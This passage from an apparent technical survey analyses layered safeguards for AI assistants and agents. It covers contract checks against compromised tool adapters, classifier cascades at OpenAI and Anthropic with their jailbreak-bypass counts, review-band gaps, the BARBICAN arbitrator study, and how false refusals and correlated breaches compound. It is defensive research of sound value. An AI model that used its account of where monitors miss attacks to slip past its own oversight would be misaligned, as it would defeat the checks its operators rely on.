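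If the adapter inserts an attacker's account instead, the usual checks still pass. The operation is still a payment, so a list of permitted tools allows it. The adapter's signature is genuine because the adapter produced the request. A permit issued after this step matches the payment because it describes the altered version. None of these checks confirms that the account receiving the money belongs to the alias the gateway approved.

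Zheng and Yang add that connection as a condition which a separate verifier tests:

$$M_{\text{alias}}(v_{\text{in}}, v_{\text{out}}, w) = \text{true}$$

Here $v_{\text{in}}$ is the alias, $v_{\text{out}}$ is the account number, and $w$ is a statement, signed by a trusted directory, that the two belong together. The statement also names the task and the adapter and has an expiry time. A compromised adapter cannot forge it. But if the directory is wrong, the money goes to the wrong account even though every signature is valid.

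They describe four ways in which context goes wrong between controls:

- Truncation drops a field that a later decision needs, as the bank's misplaced redactor did.
- Amplification gives the output more authority than the input justified, for instance when a summary of someone's email becomes an instruction.
- Rebinding reuses an approval for a different person, task, value or destination, like the cached "Yes, please send it".
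- Staleness or replay means using an approval after it has expired, after the policy has changed, or a second time.

A short proof shows that a better classifier cannot repair truncation. Let $q$ be a stage that drops a field, and let $D$ be the correct decision, which depends on that field. Then there are two requests, $E$ and $E'$, with

$$q(E) = q(E') \quad\text{but}\quad D(E) \ne D(E')$$

Any deterministic stage that receives only $q$'s output treats both requests alike, so it is wrong about one of them. At the bank, $E$ could be a letter asking an aunt to send money to a known scam account, and $E'$ the same letter with her grandson's account. After redaction they are identical. The bank can refuse both, or it can pass on the missing fact separately. For example, the redactor could compare each number with the scam list before replacing it, and add a label that reads "on the scam list"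 or "not on the list". Later stages could then distinguish the two letters without receiving the account number.

### Contracts and composition conditions

CONTINUITY, the system that Zheng and Yang built, gives every component a contract:

$$C_i = (A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i)$$

$A_i$ is what the component assumes about its input and $G_i$ is what it guarantees about its output. $P_i$ lists the fields it must leave alone, and $M_i$ lists the changes it may make, each with a condition like the one for aliases. Wang and colleagues' rule that one control's guarantee must imply the next one's assumption covers $A_i$ and $G_i$. $P_i$ and $M_i$ deal with rewriting. The verifier compares the security fields before and after each step and rejects any change that the contract does not justify.

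In the prototype, a request passes through a memory component, a policy gateway and an adapter. Each component receives a tag when it passes its checks, and the next component requires that tag. A component that fails receives no tag, so the sequence cannot continue after a failed check. The operator also assigns a signing key to each position, so an attacker who steals the adapter's key cannot use it to impersonate the gateway.

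Zheng and Yang prove that seven conditions are together sufficient. The bank's failures in the table are invented.

| Condition | Requirement | How the bank could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | Trusted issuers vouch for the requester and the limits of the task | The stack believes a "staff" flag set in the customer's browser |
| Contract compatibility | Earlier guarantees support each component's assumptions | The pattern filter expects account numbers after redaction |
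| Context continuity | Every changed security field has a checked justification | A step restores the wrong account number in a letter |
| Non-amplification | No component adds authority, or clears untrusted data for use, without a separate grant | A summary of a web page loses its "outside source" label |
| Canonical action binding | The permit and the final component refer to the same complete action | The addressee changes after approval |
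| Fresh finality | The final component rechecks, just before acting, that the permit is current and unused | A letter goes out after the customer has withdrawn consent |
| Complete mediation | Every route to the action has such a final check | A staff tool sends letters without using the stack |

If all seven conditions hold and nobody can forge the signatures or fingerprints, every protected action has a valid chain of authorization, even if an attacker completely controls the model. But this guarantee offers only weak protection against harm. The fraudster who writes to an elderly aunt is a real customer with permission to request letters, so the request could satisfy all seven conditions. The bank would still need its filter and classifiers.

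Useful tasks often need data from outside, such as the amount on an invoice. CONTINUITY allows such data through a release, in which a trusted validator permits one value from one source to set one field for one task. The release also sets limits, for example 1 to 20,000 cents. Because it specifies the exact value, a release for 5,000 cents does not cover 6,000, although both are within the limits. If the release is missing, CONTINUITY escalates the request instead of refusing it, since the value may be legitimate.

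### Results of the CONTINUITY tests

Zheng and Yang defined 32 classes of fault and placed each in four settings: office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. They wrote 20 variants of each combination, which made 2,560 attacks. They added 700 legitimate tasks and 200 ambiguous tasks that lacked a release, then ran all 3,460 scenarios through seven configurations.

| Configuration | What it checks | Attacks that caused a harmful effect |
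|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | Nothing | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gateway policy | Authority and policy at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Provenance gateway | The same, plus the sources of the data | 84.4% |
| Effect-bound permit | That the action carried out matches its permit | 81.3% |
| Gateway and final permit | Gateway policy, then a permit for the final action | 65.6% |
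| CONTINUITY | All of the contract and final checks | 0% |

Every configuration completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which included a real change from an alias to an address, so CONTINUITY's zero did not come from forbidding changes. The strongest incomplete configuration checks both ends of the sequence but not the middle. Its permit describes the action as it leaves the adapter, which is the weakness in the payment example.

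These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, built the system, the faults and the incomplete configurations, and say they did not sample the faults from real attacks. They inserted each harmful action directly instead of running a language model. The 20 variants differ in names and values but follow the same template, so 65.6% means 84 of 128 combinations of fault and setting. Including more faults that the gateway catches would lower this percentage. The zero is good evidence that the code enforces the rules Zheng and Yang wrote, but it provides no evidence about faults they did not think of.

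The ablations, which switched off one check at a time, are more useful to someone deciding what to build first. Removing the record of each field's source reopened 24 of the 128 combinations, as did dropping the contract checks or leaving one route without a final check. Removing origin authentication reopened 16, and removing release validation reopened 12. Switching off replay protection or the signed statements for changed fields reopened eight each. Removing any one of nine other checks reopened four. Removing the rule that authority may never increase reopened none, because other checks rejected the same faults, but the rule may be the only protection against faults outside this set.

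Producing and checking the evidence took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding the network, the model and permanent storage, which is short compared with a 50-millisecond classifier. Writing the contracts will probably be more of a burden. The prototype supports only one kind of security-relevant change, replacing an alias, and a real product would need a separate rule for each currency conversion or format change.

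### When a check needs history

Even with accurate labels, two acceptable tool calls can leak data together, as they did in Doshi and colleagues' calendar example. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe an agent with two ordinary tools, one that reads a database and one that updates a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and track work. The agent has permission for both. But a database read followed by a GitHub update could carry confidential records to an outside service, so ToolGuardian denies the pair. In simplified form, its rule blocks a workflow when

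$$\exists\, i < j:\ \text{SensitiveRead}(i) \wedge \text{ExternalUpdate}(j) \wedge \neg\,\text{AllowedFlow}$$

A stage that receives only the GitHub call cannot check whether the task has read sensitive data. Passing it one label with that information is enough, and exposes much less than a stored transcript of everything the agent did.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the policy on 12 scenarios with a single call and eight with several steps. They wrote it as formal logic, as ordinary code and as a prompt for a language model, and all three versions got all 20 scenarios right. When they removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary code, it still judged the 12 single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer workflows. When they removed the explicit rules from the prompt but left the facts in place, the model blocked four legitimate scenarios and allowed a harmful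 one. The perfect scores mean little because the benchmark is tiny and they designed it together with the rules. But the code's four failures show that a policy can score 100% on single calls and still get half of the longer workflows wrong.

The rule as printed depends on the order and type of the calls, not on whether the update contains any of the records. It would stop an agent from closing an unrelated GitHub ticket after looking up a customer, unless someone had written an exception. Labelling the data itself is more precise, but the label has to stay attached through every summary and rewrite, and CONTINUITY's tests include several faults in which it is lost. For sensitive data, labelling the whole task is cruder but probably the safer starting point, with exceptions for workflows known to be harmless.

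The label should last as long as the agent can access the data, including from any saved memory. If it expires after ten minutes while the record is still in the model's context, the agent can then send the record out. If the label lasts all day, one lookup in the morning blocks every external update until evening.

### A register of shared fields

An operator can catch many of these faults on paper by filling in a table with one row for each field that one stage writes and another reads. The first row lists the questions, and the other rows give possible answers for the bank.

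| Field | Writer | Reader | Default if missing | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Name and meaning* | *Who may set it, and what deletes copies from outside?* | *Which stages act on it?* | *What does each reader do without it?* | *Which event or time makes it invalid?* |
| Input risk score | Input classifier | Combining code, reviewers | "Not computed", never 0; the error policy applies | Any change to the text |
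| Scam-list label | Redactor, before it replaces the number | Both classifiers | Escalate if the text has a placeholder | A change to the text or the list |
| Source label | Code that fetches the text | Output classifier, tool checks | "Outside source" | When no copy of the text remains in context or memory |
| Session risk total | One counter service | Input classifier | Rebuild it from the log | End of the session |
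| Cached verdict | The stage that reached it | The same stage | Run the check | Any change to the policy, the classifier or the context |
| "Input checked" marker | Retry code; the outermost server deletes it from incoming requests | Code that chooses the stages | "Not checked" | One retry, or any change to the text |
| Reviewer's approval | Review tool | Code that sends the reply | "Not approved" | One use, or any change to the reply |
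| Blocking threshold | A reviewed configuration file | Both classifiers | Last good value | Replacement of the classifier |

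## Sending uncertain cases to a further check

The bank's classifiers escalate any message that scores from 0.6 up to 0.8 to a member of staff, who decides the case. Many operators run a slower, more accurate classifier on these messages before they involve a person. In this design, which engineers call a cascade, a faster check settles the clear cases and forwards the rest, which form the review band.

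A cascade saves computation and can prevent many legitimate users from being refused. But the further check can help only with requests that reach it, and only if the system's rules allow its verdict to change the outcome.

### A million requests through two classifiers

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A fast classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It forwards the flagged requests to a slow classifier, which confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The service refuses only the requests that the slow classifier confirms.

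| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Forwarded by the fast classifier | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Refused after the slow classifier | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The cascade catches 85.5% of the harmful requests and refuses 0.1% of the legitimate ones (999 requests). The fast classifier alone would have caught 95% of the harmful requests but refused 19,980 legitimate ones. The slow classifier runs on only 2.1% of the traffic, and about one in 22 of the requests it checks is harmful, compared with one in a thousand in the full traffic.

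Let $p$ be the harmful share of all requests. If the fast classifier flags a share $r_1$ of harmful and $f_1$ of harmless requests, and the slow one confirms shares $r_2$ and $f_2$ of what it receives, then

$$\text{catch rate} = r_1 r_2,\qquad \text{false refusal rate} = f_1 f_2,\qquad \pi = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)f_1}$$

where $\pi$ is the harmful share of the review band.

This cascade refuses a request only if both classifiers flag it. Under "any block wins", an extra check can catch more harm but adds false refusals. In the cascade, the slow classifier instead removes false refusals, but it may lower the catch rate and can't raise it above the fast classifier's 95%. The fast classifier therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because its flags trigger a second check that takes a little computing, rather than an immediate refusal.

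The rates $r_2$ and $f_2$ have to be measured on forwarded requests. A slow classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic may well flag 5% of the harmless requests that another classifier has already forwarded as suspicious. Multiplying 2% by 0.5% would give 100 false refusals in this example, a tenth of the actual number.

### Cascades at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's biology safeguards have two tiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the first tier as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, runs only on content that the first identifies as biology-related. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, so a topic filter should miss little. But it also forwards harmless biology homework, and any false refusals fall on people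 who work in or study biology.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Safety Reasoner, an internal model that checks content against a written policy. The model is slow, so smaller classifiers select the content it assesses. In some cases it runs asynchronously, which keeps the service fast, but a user may receive part of a reply before the check finishes.

More recent OpenAI models have further checks. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models run with activation classifiers, which read a model's internal signals while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The system also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time. On the largest model, the cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That figure includes an unknown number of legitimate requests,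 and OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences users. Users can retry a prompt on a less capable model, which makes a false refusal less disruptive than a plain block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Anthropic generated their training data from a written set of rules, or constitution. The paper reported that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

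Cunningham and colleagues built three successors and had people try to get past each one. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious bypasses found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
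| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the fast classifier uses about a third as much compute as the slow one and forwards about 10% of traffic to it. The fast classifier accounts for about 77% of the total compute because it runs on all traffic. The full system uses less compute than the single exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4, but most of that saving came from a newer slow classifier, which alone would have cut compute threefold. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

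To save more compute, the researchers needed a first stage that added almost none. They replaced the existing one with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal signals that the guarded model already computes. In December 2025 they tested this version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, so the further check cleared about 99 in every 100 requests it received.

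The slow classifier's verdict does not replace the probe's in this version. For escalated requests, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Averaging works here because the probe adds evidence that the slow classifier lacks. The probe's scores differ more from the slow classifier's than another text classifier's scores do.

The compute savings are well established, but the differences in robustness are less certain. If the earlier design and the exchange classifier were equally robust and every attempt were independent, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 2 would occur about a quarter of the time. For the cascade with the probe, the chance is about 15%. Expert testers outside the main programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across the questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

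The headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% overstates the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of live requests, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade it replaced.

### Reading the request and the reply together

The exchange classifier was added because testers found two weaknesses in the earlier pair of classifiers. Some requests split harmful content into pieces that each looked harmless, and the request classifier allowed them. Some replies could be understood only alongside the request, so the classifier that received only the reply allowed them.

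The reply "Yes, that wording should convince her" is harmless if a bank customer asked about a birthday invitation, but harmful if they asked about the letter to the elderly aunt. A classifier that receives only the reply must treat the two cases alike, which is the truncation problem that Zheng and Yang described.

An exchange classifier first assesses the request alone, then reads the reply in small batches as the model writes it, with the request still in context. Cunningham and colleagues gave the existing request classifier the whole exchange rather than training a new one. This took 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now read the replies, which led them to build the cascade.

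### Where the review band begins and ends

An operator also has to decide which scores count as uncertain. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a cascade of three stages. A pattern filter comes first, followed by a classifier that counts words and letter sequences and runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). The last stage is a small neural network on a graphics processor (GPU). With a score $s$ and a margin $\delta$, the rule for the band is

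$$\text{block if } s > 0.5+\delta,\qquad \text{allow if } s < 0.5-\delta,\qquad \text{otherwise escalate}$$

They set the margin $\delta$ to 0.15, which escalates scores from 0.35 to 0.65. This worked for attacks on the model's safety training, but not for toxic comments, where the CPU classifier performed best with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers scores from 0 to 0.30. Only 8% of the comments were toxic and most scored low, so the cascade escalated 99.5% of all the comments. A margin of 0.05 covered only scores from 0.10 to 0.20 and reduced the average time from 75 to 59 milliseconds.

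Leaving the band centred on 0.5 would take less compute but be less safe, because the cascade would allow all comments scoring between 0.15 and 0.35, which the classifier alone would have flagged. An operator who changes a threshold therefore has to recalculate the band. Setting the two edges separately is safer, with the lower edge limiting how many harmful requests pass unchecked and the upper edge limiting how many legitimate requests the fast stage refuses.

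Even a well-placed band cannot correct a classifier's confident mistakes, because their scores fall outside it. Majhi and colleagues trained the classifiers on attacks from four collections and tested them on 3,196 attacks from five others. With only the pattern filter and the CPU classifier, the cascade missed 2,307 attacks. Adding the neural network behind them still left 1,910 missed, because the CPU classifier had scored those attacks low enough to pass without escalation. The neural network alone missed only about 80, so at least 1,830 of the cascade's misses were gaps, meaning attacks the neural network would have caught if it had received them. Sending everything to the neural network would also cause false alarms, since it wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the same test.

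Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. On familiar attacks, the wider margin changed F1 by 0.001. An operator who tunes the margin on familiar examples will therefore find that a narrow one is just as accurate and slightly faster, and will give up the wider margin that helps when attacks change. The researchers also trained a small model on undisguised prompts to choose what to escalate. It escalated only 0.4% of disguised prompts and did worse than a fixed margin.

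In the million-request example, if a new kind of attack cut the share of harmful requests that the fast classifier flags from 95% to 28%, the overall catch rate would fall from 85.5% to about 25%. The slow classifier's own figures could still look normal. Sending the slow classifier a random 1% of unflagged requests would reveal the change. This would add about 9,800 checks, and the sample would contain about seven harmful requests, compared with about 0.5 normally.

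Adding the pattern filter in front of the CPU classifier lowered F1 on familiar attacks from 0.968 to 0.909. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot let through attacks that the classifier would have caught, so the drop must come from legitimate prompts that the filter refused. If the classifier's threshold stayed the same, the filter refused at least 400 of the 2,756 harmless prompts. The filter also made the cascade about a third faster, and an operator is more likely to notice the speedup than the drop in F1.

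### When people do the further check

If human reviewers replaced the slow classifier in the million-request example and spent two minutes on each case, the 20,930 forwarded requests would take about 700 hours to review. Most operators therefore use classifiers for the middle checks and send people only the cases that remain.

Some systems rely on people to stop activity already under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that covers every internal use of the model involving tools and pages staff who can stop the work. This avoids a queue of waiting requests, but an agent may act before anyone responds to the page.

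If requests do wait, the operator needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. Suppose the million requests arrive in one day and reviewers, who are as accurate as the slow classifier, can decide only 15,000 of the 20,930 cases. The other 5,930 are not decided in time.

| What happens to cases that time out | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None do, because reviewers keep up | 855 | 999 |
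| The stack allows them | 613 | 716 |
| The stack blocks them | 882 | 6,377 |

Allowing the late cases lowers the catch rate from 85.5% to 61.3%. Blocking them raises the catch rate slightly but multiplies false refusals by more than six. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first reduces the damage from allowing the rest, if the scores are informative. Anyone can create an overload on purpose by sending many borderline messages, so the bank should limit how many places in the queue one customer can take.

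Delays begin before the queue overflows. For a single reviewer who needs two minutes per case on average, with cases arriving at random, standard queueing theory gives an average total time of

$$\frac{2\text{ minutes}}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That is 4 minutes at 50%, 20 minutes at 90% and 100 minutes at 98%. A team planned to be fully occupied will therefore miss its deadlines even on an ordinary day.

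Switching human review off has the same effect as having a reviewer who never answers. BARBICAN, a gateway that checks AI agents' tool calls, then blocks any request still waiting for review unless a release rule lets it through. This default decided far more cases than the classifier that was meant to settle them.

### BARBICAN's arbitrator

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied BARBICAN, which their own research group had built. BARBICAN first compares each input with known attack patterns, then scores how closely its meaning resembles known types of attack. These two checks decide the clear cases, and a small neural classifier, the arbitrator, judges the uncertain ones.

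The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway, half of them attacks. It caught 80.67% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.16% of the legitimate prompts. The review band contained 7,453 prompts, and 96.82% of those were attacks.

The usual way to measure a stage's contribution is to switch it off and count what changes. Of 19 layered defences the researchers examined, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating their stages. Removing a stage requires deciding what happens to the requests it would have judged, but only one of the 19 papers stated this fully. The researchers therefore switched the arbitrator off in three ways. They also left it running and replaced its answers with a fixed verdict, a method they call substitution.

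| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, and the gateway treats the band as allowed | 674 |
| Off, and the band stays in review without a verdict | 135 |
| Off, and the gateway uses its own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as "malicious" | 12 |
| On, with the verdict fixed at "malicious" | 12 |
| On, with the verdict fixed at "benign" | 140 |

The first figure probably overstates the importance of this stage, because most of the difference came from moving the band out of review, which disabled the rule that blocks unresolved cases. A later check then blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 prompts again and let 686 through. The normal gateway had released 12 of these, so 674 results changed, all but one for the worse.

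The fixed verdicts show how little the arbitrator's answers mattered. When it always answered "malicious", 12 decisions changed, all for the better, because the arbitrator had been releasing attacks. When it always answered "benign", the gateway released those 12 and 140 more. The arbitrator could affect only these 152 prompts, all of them attacks.

The other prompts stayed blocked whatever the arbitrator returned. In the normal run, the arbitrator classified 1,342 prompts as benign, but the gateway still blocked 1,330 of them because they failed the conditions for release.

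### A limit on what the further check can add

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turn this into a general bound. Let $B$ be the review band and $A$ the part of it that a "benign" verdict would release. A request in $B$ but outside $A$ stays blocked whatever the verdict, so changing verdicts can alter at most $|A|$ decisions.

Now compare a real classifier with one that always returns "malicious", which blocks the whole band. The real one can improve on it only by releasing legitimate requests in $A$, so it can gain at most $|A_{\text{ben}}|$ correct decisions, where $A_{\text{ben}}$ is the legitimate part of $A$. Similarly, it can improve on a constant "benign" verdict only by blocking attacks in $A$, written $A_{\text{mal}}$. Compared with whichever constant is better,

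$$\text{gain} \le \min\big(|A_{\text{ben}}|,\ |A_{\text{mal}}|\big)$$

The proof assumes that the release rules use only the verdict, not the score behind it, that decisions outside the band do not depend on the stage, and that one request does not affect the next. The last assumption fails in a stack with session counters.

In BARBICAN, $|A_{\text{ben}}|$ is zero, so even a perfect classifier in that position could not have made more correct decisions than one that always outputs "malicious".

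In the million-request cascade, every forwarded request can still be allowed or refused, so $A_{\text{ben}}$ contains 19,980 requests and $A_{\text{mal}}$ contains 950. The slow classifier makes 1,094 mistakes on them (95 missed attacks and 999 false refusals), while allowing everything would make only 950. If both kinds of mistake count equally, as they do in the bound, the slow classifier is worse than no check. It becomes worthwhile once a missed attack is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false refusal, which is nearly always the case. An operator should therefore weight the two kinds of mistake separately before deciding that a stage is useless.

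### Why a better classifier barely helped

A wrong setting made the arbitrator split its input into the wrong pieces, and it ranked the prompts in its band worse than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random legitimate prompt, was about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

Repairing the setting raised this to 0.79, but the gateway became slightly worse. Of the 55 decisions that changed, 48 changed for the worse. The repaired arbitrator answered "benign" about twice as often. The only prompts that answer could release were attacks, so the gateway released 53 attacks instead of 12.

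The researchers next replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier from Meta, which reached 0.92 on the band. It correctly recognised 202 legitimate prompts there, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed. When the researchers put the same classifier in the earlier stage that scores meaning, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught slightly more attacks (81.31%) and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate prompts (3.69%).

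Using the upgraded classifier in both places lowered the share of attacks caught to 75.94% and made the gateway worse than using it in only one. The new scores from the earlier stage happened to satisfy the conditions for releasing a prompt, so the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts, which had been harmless before, now let attacks through.

One of the two things that limited the arbitrator depends on the test data. The band was almost all attacks partly because half of the 25,000 prompts were attacks. BARBICAN sent about 58% of the attacks and 1.9% of the legitimate prompts to the band. At those rates, a million requests containing 1,000 attacks would produce a band of roughly 580 attacks and 18,900 legitimate requests. Only 3% of the band would be harmful, so an arbitrator would have plenty of legitimate requests to rescue.

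The release rule would still stop it. In a separate test set, attacks made up less than half of the band, and Prompt Guard 2 labelled 114 legitimate inputs there as benign, but the gateway blocked them all. In ordinary traffic, such a rule would refuse thousands of customers whom the arbitrator had cleared, and retraining the arbitrator would not help them.

### The same test on public classifiers

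One gateway from one research group is narrow evidence, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a simulated cascade from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 sorted the inputs, and Llama Guard 3, another Meta classifier, judged the uncertain ones. The further check was useful in this cascade. Attacks made up 47.75% of the uncertain inputs, and a "benign" verdict could release 1,231 legitimate prompts. Llama Guard 3 made 972 more correct decisions than labeling every uncertain input "malicious" would have, and 519 more than labeling every one "benign".

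The researchers then moved the band to other parts of the score range, taking 3,000 prompts each time. Where about half the prompts were attacks, the two better classifiers achieved 63% and 70% of the largest possible gain after the researchers adjusted the classifiers' thresholds to the band. Where at least 97% were attacks, the largest possible gain was at most 80 decisions, and the best classifier gained 31 to 52.

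With thresholds chosen for the whole test set, both classifiers lost several hundred decisions in those concentrated bands under the most permissive release rule. A threshold suited to a mixed population produces too many "benign" verdicts when nearly every request is an attack. It should produce too many "attack" verdicts when the band is mostly harmless, as in the million-request example. In either case, the operator has to tune the further check on forwarded requests.

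SafeHarness, an independently built defence, has a further check that cannot affect whether it raises an alarm. It sends an input to a language model only if a pattern has matched, then raises the alarm if either the pattern or the model detects an attack. Because the pattern has already matched, the alarm goes off whatever the model returns. The model may still be useful because it also rewrites the text that the agent receives.

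### An automated check for stages without influence

The researchers turned substitution into a test that runs whenever developers change the software. It is based on mutation testing, which breaks a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. The test runs the stack normally and then with the further check fixed at "benign". Fixing it at "malicious" doesn't require another run, because that verdict blocks the whole band. The test flags a problem if the real check does not clearly outperform both fixed verdicts. If the check could release at least 25 legitimate inputs, the test also compares it with random verdicts.

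They tried the test on 42 arrangements of the public cascade with four kinds of deliberate fault. They compared it with a check for worse overall results and a check of the classifier's AUC on its band.

| Fault | Substitution test | Worse overall results | AUC on the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's ranking is reversed | 31 of 42 | 31 | 36 |
| Noise replaces most of the ranking | 29 | 32 | 36 |
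| The release rule never releases anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| The threshold has drifted | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The substitution test found every case of a closed release rule, which the AUC check cannot detect because the classifier itself still works. The AUC check was better at finding a broken classifier, and the check of overall results was better at finding a drifted threshold, so an operator needs all three.

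The reported false alarm rate is zero because the test flagged none of the 17 healthy classifiers that clearly beat both constants. That rate excludes the other 25 arrangements, in which a healthy classifier was flagged for failing to beat a constant. Those flags are correct about the stage's influence, but they will confuse a developer who expects a flag to mean a fault. The researchers let a team declare such a stage redundant, so that the flag no longer stops the release.

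They also ran the test on six versions from BARBICAN's history. In early versions, a store of known attacks contained entries from the test prompts. The band then held 18,830 prompts, and a "benign" verdict could release 3,309 legitimate ones. After the developers removed those entries, the gateway wrongly blocked far fewer legitimate prompts, and the number the arbitrator could release fell to zero. The test flagged the arbitrator in every later version, including the one with the repaired setting.

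## Measuring what the assembled stack blocks and refuses

An operator who has tested every stage alone can combine the results into a prediction for the whole stack, called a composition estimate. This takes much less work than attacking the assembled stack, but the prediction can be far too optimistic. Two short calculations show the assumptions behind it.

### How false refusals compound

A false refusal is a legitimate request that gets no answer, whichever stage or model caused it. If stage $i$ refuses a share $f_i$ of legitimate requests and the stages make their mistakes independently, the stack refuses

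$$F = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)$$

The introduction's five stages each refuse 2%, so together they would refuse 9.6% if their mistakes were independent. The total could range from 2%, if the mistakes overlapped completely, to 10%, if they never overlapped. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when the rates are small, and 9.6% is a cautious estimate, provided each stage refuses the same requests in the stack as it does alone.

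*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, applies this calculation to seven layers of protection. Using refusal rates estimated from published work, it puts the total at 7.8% if every layer can block independently. The designers consider that unacceptable for a public service, so three of the layers only add to a running risk score instead of blocking on their own, which brings the modelled total below 3%. But they acknowledge that the score may climb during a long, legitimate conversation about benefits and cause the same double-blocking as the bank's running total.

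Measurements show that guardrails refuse some of the same requests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences alone and in combination. Two output classifiers lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 4.1% and 6.8% separately, and by 7.4% together. The loss would have been nearer 11% if they had never refused the same request.

### How breaches combine

The breach rate is the share of harmful attempts that succeed against a stage or a stack. When any block is final, an attempt has to get past every stage. Let $X_1$ equal 1 if an attempt gets past stage 1 and 0 if it does not, let $X_2$ do the same for stage 2, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two breach rates. The average of $X_1X_2$ is the share that gets past both, $P_{12}$, and each variable has variance $p(1-p)$. By definition, their correlation is

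$$\rho = \frac{P_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Solving for $P_{12}$ gives

$$P_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose stage 1 has a breach rate of 10% and stage 2 has a breach rate of 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of attempts get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the combined breach rate is 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08, or 8%, which is four times as high. In that case, stage 2 stops 80% of attempts overall but only 20% of those that get past stage 1.

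The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because the share that gets past both stages cannot exceed 10%. Yang gives the limit for $p_1 \le p_2$:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

The correlation between these two stages can't exceed 0.67, and at that limit stage 2 adds nothing. An operator comparing pairs of stages should divide each correlation by its limit, because a correlation of 0.5 is much worse for these two stages than for two with equal breach rates.

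In Yang's tests, the combined miss rate depended heavily on which guardrails were paired. Of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, a set of pattern rules missed 13.4% and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with a predicted 1.1%. By the formula, the correlation between the two judges' misses is about 0.43. Nobody was trying to evade the rules in these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

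### The trade-off within one guardrail

Both formulas take each stage's error rates as given, but the operator partly chooses them. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, tested classifiers and language models on attacks and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. When they made Gemini 2.0 Flash reason step by step before judging, its F1 score rose from 0.925 to 0.983 on one set of attacks but fell from 0.963 to 0.821 on the harmless prompts.

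They conclude that extra security always involves a trade-off, but their own figures suggest that its size varies a lot. A detailed instruction without the reasoning steps raised Gemini's attack score to 0.967 and lowered the other score only to 0.957.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, found an even wider range. In one of its tests, the undefended model refused 8% of a set of harmless questions. With a single defence added, it refused between 5.2% and 100%, depending on which of 16 defences was used.

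### Seven safeguards, alone and together

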